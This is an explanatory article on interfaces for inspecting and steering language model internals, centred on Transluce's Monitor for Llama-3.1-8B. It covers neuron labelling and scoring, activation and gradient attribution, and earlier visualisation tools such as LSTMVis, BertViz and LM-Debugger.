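# Interactive interfaces for inspecting and steering the internals of language models

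## What is an interface for looking inside a language model?

A language model computes a very large number of intermediate values to produce each word, and a chat window shows none of them. An interface for looking inside the model displays some of those values next to the conversation, usually with a short description of each, and lets a person change them and run the model again. The nonprofit lab Transluce released one such interface, Monitor, in October 2024. It works on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta whose weights anyone can download.

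In one short session, a commenter on Transluce's founding letter asked Llama "How many rs are in berry?" and it answered zero. Monitor showed groups of neurons (small units inside the model) that were active on the question, some of them related to currency and Indian cities. "Rs" is the abbreviation for the rupee. When the commenter suppressed those neurons, Llama changed its answer to two, which is correct. Someone who already suspected the rupee could instead have searched for "Indian currency", found the neurons whose descriptions were closest in meaning, and turned those down.

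This is weak evidence. The commenter reports one successful change on one question, and doesn't report trying to suppress an unrelated group of neurons of the same size. The rupee neurons may have caused the error, or the model may have been so unsure of its answer that almost any disturbance might have changed it.

### The units and their labels

Llama and similar models first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split varies between models; the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Each token becomes a long list of numbers, called a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the vector and adds its own output to it, and this running total at a token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector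 into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token from that distribution. It then appends the new token to the text and runs again to produce another.

Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward network, or MLP, works on one token position at a time, and its units are the neurons. A neuron takes the residual stream at that position and returns a single number, its activation. For Llama-3.1-8B, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, give the calculation for neuron $i$ as

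$$\phi_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_i^1 \cdot z)\,(w_i^2 \cdot z)$$

where $z$ is the residual stream just before the MLP and the two $w$'s are weights specific to that neuron. SiLU is a smooth function that stays near zero for negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The first factor therefore works roughly as a gate, while the second can have either sign, so an activation can be strongly positive, strongly negative or close to nothing.

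A person can't interpret an activation of, say, 2.3 from the number alone. To give activations meaning, Choi and colleagues searched a million chat conversations and ten billion tokens of web text for each neuron's exemplars, the passages on which its activation peaked. A language model wrote candidate descriptions from ten to twenty exemplars at a time. A second model then tried to predict the neuron's activations on new passages from each description alone, and the description that gave the best predictions became the neuron's label. For example, a neuron with exemplars about Q-learning, confidence bounds and off-policy training has a label that begins "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning".

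Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. Choi and colleagues labelled each neuron twice, once for its positive values and once for its negative ones, because the two sides can differ. One neuron, for example, goes strongly negative on text about Portland and Puget Sound, and strongly positive on the eastern Sierra, East Coast beers and a timestamp in US Eastern time. This makes about 917,000 labels in total. The human annotator in the same study needed about 3.6 minutes to label one side of a neuron, so labelling both sides of every neuron at that pace would take some 55,000 hours, more than 27 years of full-time work. The automated pipeline cost about $21,000 in fees and computing time, under five cents a neuron.

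Neurons need to be labelled only once, but every new conversation produces a new activation for every neuron at every token. A hundred-token exchange produces about 46 million activations, the kind of data that Transluce's founders called "megabytes of arbitrary floating-point numbers". That is too much for anyone to read, so an interface has to select which activations to show, for instance by their size or by attribution, an estimate of how much a unit contributed to a chosen output token. Monitor also groups active neurons with similar labels into clusters and has a language model name each cluster. Transluce calls this component the AI linter.

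Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues, for example, found "bible" neurons in Llama that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes vague neuron labels to the practice of writing a single description per neuron.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. They hope that each direction, called an SAE feature, has one meaning, unlike a neuron, which has several. Neuronpedia, an open-source website for browsing such units, lists a feature from layer 21 of Llama-3.1-8B with the label "references to biblical texts and verses". This feature comes from *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of 256 autoencoders that covers all 32 layers and has millions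 of features.

However, someone has to train new autoencoders for each model. Choi and colleagues give this as one reason for using neurons, and say that good neuron labels already proved useful for understanding the model. Later work from Transluce, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), starts from the premise that neurons tend to be harder to interpret than SAE features, but reports that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. This result is a good reason to keep working with neurons, though it doesn't make their labels more accurate.

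### Inspecting, searching and steering

Once the units have labels, a person can do three things. The first is to inspect, which means looking at which units were active on a given text, and at their labels and exemplars, without changing anything.

Searching means starting from a concept and finding the units related to it. As of November 2026, Neuronpedia's home page offers a search over 50 million units. A user can enter a description, which the site matches by meaning against the units' labels, or an ordinary text, which the site runs through a model to find the units that respond most.

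Steering means changing the model's behaviour by altering its internal activations while keeping the prompt and weights the same. Monitor does this by clamping a neuron, which fixes its activation at a set value. Other tools add a direction to the residual stream.

In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) instead distinguish inspecting, steering and editing. Steering covers adjustments along a continuous scale, and editing covers targeted changes and deletions. Search is not a separate category, though it probably should be for a tool like Monitor. A person who steers through a search box changes whatever the search returned, and if it returned the wrong neurons, the steering tests the wrong thing.

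### Reading a unit and intervening on it

An active unit with a sensible label shows that some information is present in the model at that point, but only an intervention can test whether the model uses it. The clearest demonstration comes from *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), a viewer that displays the residual stream as a grid, with tokens across and layers up, and uses a lens to put a word in each cell. The simplest lens, the logit lens, converts an intermediate state into the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The Jacobian lens, which produced the readings below, first adjusts that state for what the later layers usually do to it.

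Their example prompt for Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Presumably the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. "Texas" appears in the grid at two tokens. At "Dallas" it ranks high from layer 6 on, and at the last token of the prompt it is the top word at layer 25, just before "Austin" replaces it. Anyone looking at the grid would be inclined to count both as steps in the reasoning.

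Zahedi and colleagues then edited the cells. If $h$ is the vector in a cell, and $d_o$ and $d_n$ are the directions of the old and the new word (each of length one), their swap is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d_o)\,d_o + s\,|h \cdot d_o|\,d_n$$

The second term removes however much of the old word is in the cell, and the third adds the new word at $s$ times that amount, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. Swapping Texas for California at the "Dallas" token, at layer 21, changed the answer from Austin (92%) to Sacramento (89%). Across a larger set of similar questions, a swap at the city's token could redirect the answer 92 to 98 percent of the time. The state was just as legible at the final token, but the model did not use it there.

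Zahedi and colleagues also found the opposite error, in which the Jacobian lens missed information that the model depended on. On prompts that asked for antonyms or French translations, the lens ranked the word only about 200th at its own token at layer 4, and swaps along the lens's directions succeeded at most 7 percent of the time. But when they replaced the entire vector with one from a prompt containing a different word, the answer changed to match that word in 80 to 88 percent of cases.

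They also ran the control that the berry session lacked, changing the cell by the same amount in a random direction. On the fact-lookup questions, where the swaps worked best, this produced the target answer at most 1 percent of the time. The percentages come from one small model and from lens directions, so we can't use them to estimate how often a labelled neuron in Llama is idle. The same reasoning still applies to a neuron's label, because the label is a reading. Choi and colleagues say explicitly that their labels describe what information a unit carries and leave open how the model arrives at its decisions.

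People new to the subject seem to see that a model may not use the information a tool displays. Before designing their own tool, Lincroft and colleagues had thirteen philosophy graduate students, none with a background in machine learning research, explore Llama-3.1-8B with the logit lens. Several asked, unprompted, for a way to test whether the model really uses what the lens shows. Changing an activation can help test this, but it has limits. If the answer changes, this shows only that the changed activation was sufficient to produce the new answer in that context, and a forceful change may also disturb other things in the model.

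### Who builds these tools, and for whom

Jacob Steinhardt, who leads an AI safety group at UC Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher at MIT, founded Transluce. In a letter explaining why they built Monitor, they argue that companies cannot be the main judges of their own models' safety because they have a commercial conflict of interest, so outsiders need tools that anyone can examine. They also argue that models contain too much internal data for people to analyse by hand, so AI systems will have to do much of the explaining. Transluce demonstrated Monitor at its launch, along with the labelling pipeline and an agent that searches for prompts that produce a behaviour the user specifies.

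Both arguments have limits. If AI systems write the explanations, the user reads one model's description of another and has to trust both. For public oversight, an interface of this type needs access to activations, which outsiders have only for models with open weights. A reader of the letter asked how Transluce's tools would work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, whose weights are closed. The agent can work on them because it needs only a model's replies, but Monitor would need the company that owns the model to grant access to its activations.

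It is unclear how many people use Monitor. Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, a fundraising page and so not a neutral source, claims more than 12,000 downloads of the neuron descriptions. It also claims that more than 25 organisations use Docent, a different tool for analysing transcripts of AI agents, but it gives no figure for Monitor.

Neuronpedia is older and broader. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it, and it began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT2-Small, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*. It runs on grants and donations, some from Anthropic, and now hosts releases from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Fudan University and others. Companies have built interfaces too. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, released one for Llama-3-8B a month before Monitor appeared, with SAE features as its units. Goodfire has since deprecated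 the demo and its API, according to a February 2026 notice at the top of its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. University groups built many of the others, including *PatchLens* (Northeastern) and *MicroLens* (mostly Stanford).

Most of these interfaces are for specialists. Huang and colleagues classified eleven interfaces under their scheme, two of them for image generators, and found only three meant for lay users. Those three show or adjust things like a chatbot's personality traits or its guesses about the user's age and background, and none uses a catalogue of neurons. It is therefore unclear what non-specialists can learn from a tool like Monitor, beyond seeing an answer change.

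Such a tool can also mislead its users, and expertise may not help much. One feature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Neuronpedia has two labels, each from a different language model. One label is just the word "the", and the other describes key terms of Christian doctrine, especially references to the Bible, God and Christ. A user would probably skip the feature after seeing only the first label, but might build a theory on it after seeing only the second.

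## Which tools came before neurons had written labels?

Language models wrote both of those labels. Before 2023, people who wanted to know what a unit in a language model did usually had to look at a display of it and name it themselves. For about eight years, researchers looked for better things to display, and a few of their tools also let users change something and see the result.

### Pictures of image units

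Many of the early interfaces were for networks that classify images, where a tool can draw what a unit responds to. In 2015 Jason Yosinski and colleagues released the Deep Visualization Toolbox. Users could point a webcam at an object and watch the units respond to the live video, but they could not alter the network. For a chosen unit, the toolbox also displayed the photographs that activated it most, next to synthetic images optimised to activate it. One unit responded to faces, although the network's training categories didn't include faces.

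*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and colleagues, 2018) showed synthetic images in place of activation numbers. For any spot on a photograph of a dog and a cat, the reader saw a small picture for each of the most active units, such as a floppy ear or a snout, along with an estimate of how much the units contributed to the network's answer. *Activation Atlas* (Carter and colleagues, 2019) averaged activations from a million images and laid them out as a map. In the region that separated woks from frying pans, the pictures looked like noodles. This led Carter and colleagues to a prediction about how noodles would affect the network's answer, though they tested it by editing a photograph. When they pasted noodles onto a frying pan, the network classified it as a wok. OpenAI's Microscope (2020) was a catalogue of such pictures for the units of eight image networks, which visitors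 could browse but not change.

These pictures had no written labels, so someone looking for dog-ear units in Microscope couldn't search for "dog ear" and had to scroll until they saw something that looked like one.

### Text coloured by its units

The ideal input for a unit that reads text can't be drawn in quite the same way, so *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) coloured the text itself. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward, in this case a few hundred numbers called cells. Karpathy and colleagues trained such networks on *War and Peace* and the Linux source code, one character at a time, then coloured every character by the value of a chosen cell, from red at −1 to blue at +1. One cell tracked line length, starting each line high and falling steadily until the line break. Others switched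 on inside quotation marks or rose with the indentation of the code. One quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, even though training had passed error signals back over only 100. Readers could not change anything in these printed figures, which showed cells that someone had already picked out as good examples.

Cells as clear as these turned out to be exceptions. In *LSTMVis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) found that single units in text models rarely had a readable meaning, apart from a few for quotes, brackets and commas. Their tool therefore worked with groups of units. A user highlighted some words and set a threshold, and LSTMVis selected every unit that stayed above it throughout those words. It then listed the fifty passages in the dataset where the most similar set of units was on. Highlighting "a very marked improvement" in newspaper text returned only other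 noun phrases, which started with different words. The user had to notice that they were noun phrases, and Strobelt and colleagues note that the tool can't confirm such a guess. They checked this one separately and found that the on/off patterns did separate noun phrases from verb phrases across a larger set.

LSTMVis became hard to read above about 500 units. Automatic filtering made the display smaller, but Strobelt and colleagues dropped it because users found the results less interpretable. The tool's website had about 19,500 page views in 300 days, but only around 10 percent of visitors tried the demo, and most of them kept to the examples from the introductory video.

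Much of the same team then built *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018), a tool that let users make changes inside the model. In the paper's example, a system translating a German sentence that means "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets" left out "dark". For each step of the translation, the user saw which German words the model drew on, the most likely next words and the tree of candidate translations that the system had kept. For any internal state, the tool also listed the twenty training examples with the closest states. These neighbours served the same purpose as Monitor's exemplars, but a person had to work out what they had in common.

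In the example, the model had given "dark" almost the same probability as the word it chose, but the candidate tree never included "dark". When the user clicked on "dark" to force it, the rest of the translation was correct. The network could translate the German, so the error probably came from a search that kept too few candidates. Users could also swap input words or overwrite the weights that link German words to English ones. Overwriting these weights is steering in the sense used here, though it acts on links between words and not on anything with a meaning of its own.

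### Attention heads and edited inputs

Transformers, the family of models that includes Llama, replaced recurrent networks and gave tool builders a new component to visualize, the attention layer. Each attention layer has several parallel heads, and each head computes how much every token draws on the others. Tools can show this as lines of varying thickness between words. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) introduced BertViz, which displays these lines for one head or for all heads at once. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Vig found a head that linked "She" to "nurse" and "He" to "doctor" after the same opening sentence, which may be one place where a gender stereotype enters. Finding such a head takes patience, because a model like Google's BERT-Large has 384 heads, each with its own pattern for every input. Vig left editing the model to future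 work.

A thick line shows that a head drew on a token, but the token may have had little effect on the answer. In *exBERT*, Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) warned that attention alone can lead to faulty interpretations, and they combined it with a search like the one in LSTMVis. A user could hide a word from the model and look up the fifty closest matches to the model's internal state at that position in an annotated copy of *The Wizard of Oz*. They hid "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city". In the early layers the closest matches were mostly punctuation and words like "the", and by layer 6 they were verbs.

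exBERT came closer to automatic naming than its predecessors, because the part-of-speech tags in the corpus supplied the words. But it could only return categories that someone had annotated in advance, and the categories didn't always fit single units. At layer 5 Hoover and colleagues found that no individual head looked for the direct object of a verb. Two heads together did, with some confusion.

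*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes a browser tool from Google that combined attention, maps of internal states and highlights on the words that mattered most. Users edited the input text rather than the internal states. For example, in the review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie," the tool highlighted "not" and "ultimate." Deleting "not" turned the predicted sentiment strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" gave a mildly positive score.

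The tool could handle about 10,000 examples at once, so users could check a hunch on a whole dataset. Tenney and colleagues tested a model that matches pronouns to people, using sentences about male-dominated occupations in which the pronoun referred to the worker. The model got male pronouns right 83 percent of the time and female ones 37.5 percent. This is better evidence of bias than one suggestive attention head, and it didn't require looking inside the model, but it doesn't show where in the model the bias comes from.

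### LM-Debugger

The logit lens, published in 2020 by the blogger nostalgebraist, let tools label internal states with words without an annotated corpus. Jay Alammar's open-source library Ecco (2021) used the same approach and also displayed patterns in neuron activations. *LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to the neurons that change those states.

In GPT-2, the output of a feed-forward layer is a sum with one term per neuron:

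$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one token, $k_i$ is a fixed vector that determines when neuron $i$ fires, and $f$ is the layer's activation function. The result, $m_i$, is the neuron's activation. The other fixed vector, $v_i$, is what the neuron adds to the residual stream, and Geva and colleagues call it a value vector. Multiplying $v_i$ by the model's matrix of token embeddings gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the neuron promotes the tokens with the highest scores. One neuron in layer 15, for example, promotes "superb", "marvelous" and "terrific". The scores depend only on the weights, so they can be computed for every neuron before running any text through the model.

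On the first of the interface's two screens, a user typed a prompt and saw, for each layer, the model's top candidates for the next word before and after the feed-forward update, and the ten neurons that contributed most. With "This book is for", the top candidates in layer 4 included "example" and "instance". From layer 12 on they shifted towards the book's audience, and by layer 20 they were "anyone", "beginners", "adults" and "readers". The display left out attention layers, so their contributions appeared only as unexplained changes between one layer and the next.

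A user could also turn any neuron off, which set its activation to zero, or on, which set it to the activation of the strongest neuron in the same layer. The setting applied to the whole generated text. This is called clamping in later tools.

The second screen let users search for neurons by keyword, treating each neuron's top tokens as a small document. From any result, they could open a cluster of neurons with similar value vectors and see the cluster's top tokens as a word cloud. So in 2022 one tool already let users inspect, search for and intervene on neurons, and browse clusters of them.

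Geva and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "My wife is working as a", which it continued with "nurse", "teacher" or "waitress". They searched the model's roughly 100,000 neurons for "software", "developer" and "engineer", found two coherent ones, and turned them on. The leading continuations became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer".

This result is less impressive than it looks, because the two neurons were chosen for raising the scores of words such as "software", and turning them up did just that. The test is still useful because it shows that the token lists predict what a neuron does to the output, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 uses these neurons when it predicts a wife's job.

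For a second demonstration, they searched for phrases such as "terrible, mediocre, boring" and "spacious, superb, delicious", and used the clusters to collect five positive and six negative neurons. Turning on either set pushed restaurant reviews in the intended direction. But they show only four prompts, with ten-token continuations, and they don't measure what else changed. One of the positive continuations reads "good, good food, good staff, good people", so turning on the neurons probably made the text somewhat less fluent.

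### Labels written by a model

LM-Debugger nearly removed the need for a person to name each unit, because it produced token lists automatically. But many of the lists mix unrelated words, and users still had to name the neurons themselves. Neuroscope, a website by the researcher Neel Nanda, had the same limit on a larger scale. It had a page for each neuron in a range of small language models, showing the texts that activated the neuron most, but visitors had to work out what those texts had in common. All the tools described so far relied on people to interpret neurons, and at the pace of Choi and colleagues' annotator, naming every neuron in a large model was impractical.

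Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Researchers had already generated text descriptions of neurons in image networks, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages with the neuron's activation listed beside each token and wrote a short explanation. The explanation's score was the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those that a model predicted from the explanation alone. Choi and colleagues later used the same test for Llama's labels.

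Scoring the labels mattered as much as writing them, because it let researchers tell good labels from bad ones without reading them all. Most were bad, and OpenAI reported in its announcement that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations scoring 0.8 or more. It added that most of these neurons were "not very interesting". GPT-4's explanations were worse than human-written ones, and the method did worse on larger models. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations more strictly and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little causal effect.

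Still, labelling every neuron, even poorly, allows things that labelling a few dozen well doesn't. The cost also fell quickly. The research group EleutherAI later estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with its own pipeline, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

Written labels also made it possible to search for neurons by meaning. LM-Debugger matched keywords, so a query for "rupee" could find only neurons with that word among their top tokens. An embedding model can turn a label into a vector that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. Bills and colleagues embedded their labels, grouped them into clusters and had GPT-4 name each cluster, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog. To add search, a developer only has to embed the user's query and return the nearest labels.

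The new labels also leave out a neuron's effect on the output, which LM-Debugger's token lists described. A label written from exemplars describes the input that makes the neuron fire. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which could be preparing a capital letter for the next word or counting sentences. The label would be the same in both cases, but clamping the neuron would have different results.

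## How does Monitor turn a conversation into a list of concepts?

Monitor's labels have the same gap, but Monitor partly makes up for it in the way it chooses which neurons to show.

Transluce labeled the neurons once, before anyone used the interface. When a user sends a message, Llama replies, and Monitor ranks the neurons, either by how unusual their activations are or by how much they seem to have contributed to a chosen token. One language model then drops the neurons with uninteresting labels, another shortens the labels of the rest, and the AI linter groups those neurons into clusters.

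### Writing and scoring a label

Choi and colleagues took the exemplars from passages of only 95 tokens. The first 30 tokens were always the standard text that opens a Llama chat, even when the passage came from a web page, so Llama processed web pages as if a user had typed them. A neuron that responds to something late in a long conversation, such as a user contradicting an earlier message, may therefore have a label that doesn't mention it.

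The explainer, the model that writes the labels, was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. It read the exemplars with their most active tokens marked. One neuron in Llama's last layer had exemplars with no topic in common: a notice to shareholders, a Russian message about datasets, a Linux bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. A candidate label about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The other three candidates shown scored 0.28 or less, so a single attempt would probably have produced a bad label.

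To train the explainer, Choi and colleagues had the ordinary GPT-4o mini write 50 candidate descriptions for each side of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned a copy of it on the best ones. The ordinary version would have needed about 150 candidates to match what the fine-tuned copy achieved with 50. The fine-tuned explainer then wrote 25 candidates for each side of each neuron, about 23 million in all.

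The simulator, the model that scores the labels, was a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself. It reads a label and a passage and predicts the neuron's activation at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. For example, it might get a label about due dates and deadlines with the text "Submissions are due September 1st", and return one number for each of the text's eight tokens. The label's score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the real activations:

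$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)(a_t - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the predicted activation at token $t$, $a_t$ is the real one, and bars mark averages over all tokens in the test passages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, even if they are all twice as large, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

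Each test used 25 passages that the explainer hadn't seen. Twenty were those on which the neuron fired most strongly, and five were random. The random passages lower the scores of vague labels that would fit almost any text, but they probably do little against labels that are only somewhat too broad. If a neuron responds to reinforcement learning and its label is "machine learning", five random passages will rarely include another machine learning topic that would expose the mistake. After trying out Monitor, Choi and colleagues concluded that the score should test precision, meaning whether a label also predicts the related contexts in which the neuron is irrelevant.

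### The comparison with human labels

Choi and colleagues compared the automatic labels with human ones. They had four people describe some neurons and picked the one with consistently higher scores, who was also one of the paper's authors, to label one side of each of 100 randomly chosen neurons. This annotator read the same exemplars as the explainer, could see the simulator's scores, and revised the labels to raise them, writing about three per neuron. For each neuron, they chose the best human label and the best automatic label on one set of passages, then compared the two on a fresh set. The automatic labels averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automatic label scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons.

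The simulator may have been biased toward the automatic labels, because it was trained on labels from a similar explainer. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, which they prompted but didn't fine-tune. The scores fell to 0.38 for the automatic labels and 0.34 for the human ones, a smaller gap than before, and the automatic label scored higher on 65 neurons. The explainer also had 25 attempts per neuron and the annotator only three, which is an advantage when only the best attempt counts.

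In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a December 2024 talk, Steinhardt described the labels as "at or slightly above human quality". This is fair if quality means this score and the human is one practised annotator, but it doesn't mean the labels are good. A label with a score of 0.61 accounts for about 37 percent of the variance in its neuron's activations on the test passages (0.61 squared), and one with a score of 0.38 accounts for only 14 percent. The annotator's labels did no better, so many neurons may not have a short, accurate description.

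These scores are also hard to compare with those from other work. The same labels scored 0.61 or 0.38 depending on the simulator, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports a smaller effect of the same kind. On 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's original GPT-4 simulator gave an average score of 0.160, and a different scorer gave 0.197. The second scorer's average fell to 0.017 when it received shuffled explanations, so most of its score depended on the text of the explanation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which scores labels for SAE features, argues more generally that pipeline choices dominate the variation in scores. The increase from OpenAI's average of 0.151 for GPT-2 to 0.61 can't be read as a fourfold improvement, because the model, the texts and the simulator all changed.

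Label quality also varies by layer. The average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11, then rises. In layers 14 to 18 and the last two layers, most labels are either fairly good or fairly bad, so a list of neurons from these layers mixes the two kinds.

### Ranking by activation

By default, a neuron with a larger activation might seem more important, but neurons differ widely in scale. An activation of 1.0 may be a record for one neuron and ordinary for another. Monitor therefore divides each activation by an extreme quantile of the same neuron, the value that it exceeds about once in 100,000 tokens:

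$$\text{normalised activation} = \frac{a_i}{q_i}$$

If a neuron has an activation of 1.0 and a quantile of 4.0, dividing the first by the second gives 0.25, so the neuron is at a quarter of its own extreme level. A second neuron with the same activation but a quantile of 0.5 gets 2.0 and ranks far above the first. Monitor compares a strongly negative activation with the neuron's extreme value on the negative side.

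A result above 1 is rare for any particular neuron, but Llama has so many neurons that some of them will always be above 1. If each of its roughly 917,000 sides of neurons has its own quantile, and the conversation resembles the text that Transluce used to set the quantiles, then about nine will pass their quantile at any given token. Over a hundred tokens of ordinary conversation, this will happen about 900 times. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that something unusual is going on in the model.

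Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, used Transluce's system to record the top neurons for 54 moral prompts. Of these, 31 were versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five. They used a fixed rule to count the neuron labels that were about ethics, and found that only about 5 percent were, both on the trolley prompts and on the others. But the ethics labels ranked higher on the trolley prompts, where the first one typically came third in the list, compared with ninth on the other prompts.

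Some of the other high-ranked labels echoed the wording of the prompt. For example, when Dasdan and colleagues varied the mechanism that diverts the trolley, the high-ranked labels included some related to that mechanism. This is expected when neurons are ranked by activation, since neurons that respond to the words in a prompt will be active when Llama processes them. Dasdan and colleagues note that a high rank doesn't show that a neuron influenced Llama's moral verdicts, and that a small share of ethics labels doesn't show that ethics plays a small role.

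### Ranking by attribution

A user who wants to know why Llama produced a particular word needs a different ranking. In the berry conversation, for example, the user could select the token "zero" and ask which neurons made it more likely. The most direct method would be to set one neuron to zero, rerun the model, measure the change in the token's probability, and repeat for every neuron at every token. For a hundred-token conversation, this would take about 46 million runs. Larger models would need even more. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

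Monitor uses a shortcut. A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes when another changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every neuron at once. Monitor multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability:

$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i \cdot \frac{\partial \log p(\text{token})}{\partial a_i}$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and the log-probability of "zero" rises by 0.3 for each unit increase in activation (the gradient). The neuron's attribution is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the gradient stays constant down to an activation of 0, switching the neuron off would lower the log-probability by 0.6. This would multiply the probability by $e^{-0.6}$, or about 0.55, so 40 percent would become 22 percent. If the gradient were −0.3 instead, the attribution would be −0.6, and switching the neuron off would make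 "zero" more likely.

The two rankings can differ completely. If this neuron's quantile is 20, its normalised activation is only 0.1, which puts it near the bottom of the first list. A neuron that responds to the word "berry" might have a normalised activation of 1.25 and a gradient near zero, which would put it at the top of the first list but leave it off the second.

The attribution ranking finds neurons that are more relevant to the answer, but their labels are probably less reliable. The explainer wrote the labels from passages on which the neurons fired most strongly, but a neuron can have a large effect on the answer at a moderate activation. Choi and colleagues observed that highly attributed neurons often have activations outside the range that the labels describe.

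Comparing against zero can also produce misleading attributions. If a neuron's activation is close to 2 on almost all text, setting it to zero puts the model in a state that never occurs normally, and a high attribution may only mean that the rest of the model relies on the neuron's usual value. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by replacing an activation with its value on a second, real prompt. A chat interface can't easily do the same, because a user who types one question hasn't provided a second prompt.

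### When the gradient estimate fails

The gradient only describes the effect of small changes in an activation, but setting a neuron to zero can be a large change. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives an example. A function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the input is 2, the gradient is 0, so the attribution is 2 × 0 = 0. Yet setting the input to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

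Curves that flatten gradually cause the same problem. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), reducing an input from 1 to 0 changes the output by 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034, so the estimate is too small by a factor of about 29.

Monitor's own formula has a flat region of this kind. When Llama is almost certain of a token, the token's log-probability is already close to its maximum of zero, so small changes hardly affect it. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the chosen one leads by 5 in the model's raw scores, which gives it a probability of 99.3 percent. Suppose also that a neuron with an activation of 2 adds 5 to this lead for each unit of activation. Switching the neuron off would leave the token 5 behind, reducing its probability to 0.7 percent and its log-probability by 5. But the gradient with respect to the neuron's current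 activation is only about 0.033, so the attribution is about 0.07.

In this two-token case, the flattening shrinks every neuron's attribution by the same factor, so the sizes would be misleading but the ranking would not change. Flat regions elsewhere in the model are more harmful because they affect some neurons and not others. Kramár and colleagues found many such cases in attention layers, where a head that already attends almost entirely to one token barely responds to small changes. They fix this by recomputing the attention step exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it.

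They also found that an estimate can go wrong when a neuron affects the answer by two routes. For example, a neuron might directly raise a token's log-probability by 1.00 and also lower it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 11 percent, the two effects nearly cancel and the attribution is close to zero. To reduce these errors, Kramár and colleagues repeated the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaged the absolute values of the results.

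Estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) favours the gradient method but found that the method's estimates fitted the measured effects poorly (an R² of 0.27) and were about twice as large on average. The paper tested connections between a model's components and used a second prompt as the baseline, so its figures don't carry over to Monitor. Still, they suggest that users should be cautious about treating an attribution as a measurement.

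Kramár and colleagues still found gradient estimates much better than the other fast methods they tested. They recommend using the estimates to decide where to look first, then testing the top candidates by replacing their activations and running the model again. Monitor's users can do something similar by clamping a listed neuron to zero and checking whether the answer changes. This removes false positives, but it can't recover a neuron that the estimate ranked too low to list.

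### Dropping and shortening labels

A ranked list of neurons would still be tedious to read, because many labels describe punctuation, fragments of words and the like. Transluce had people mark about 1,000 labels and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o mini on them to recognise uninteresting ones. Monitor removes the neurons whose labels this model classifies as uninteresting. A second copy of GPT-4o mini, prompted rather than fine-tuned, shortens the remaining labels, and the AI linter then groups them.

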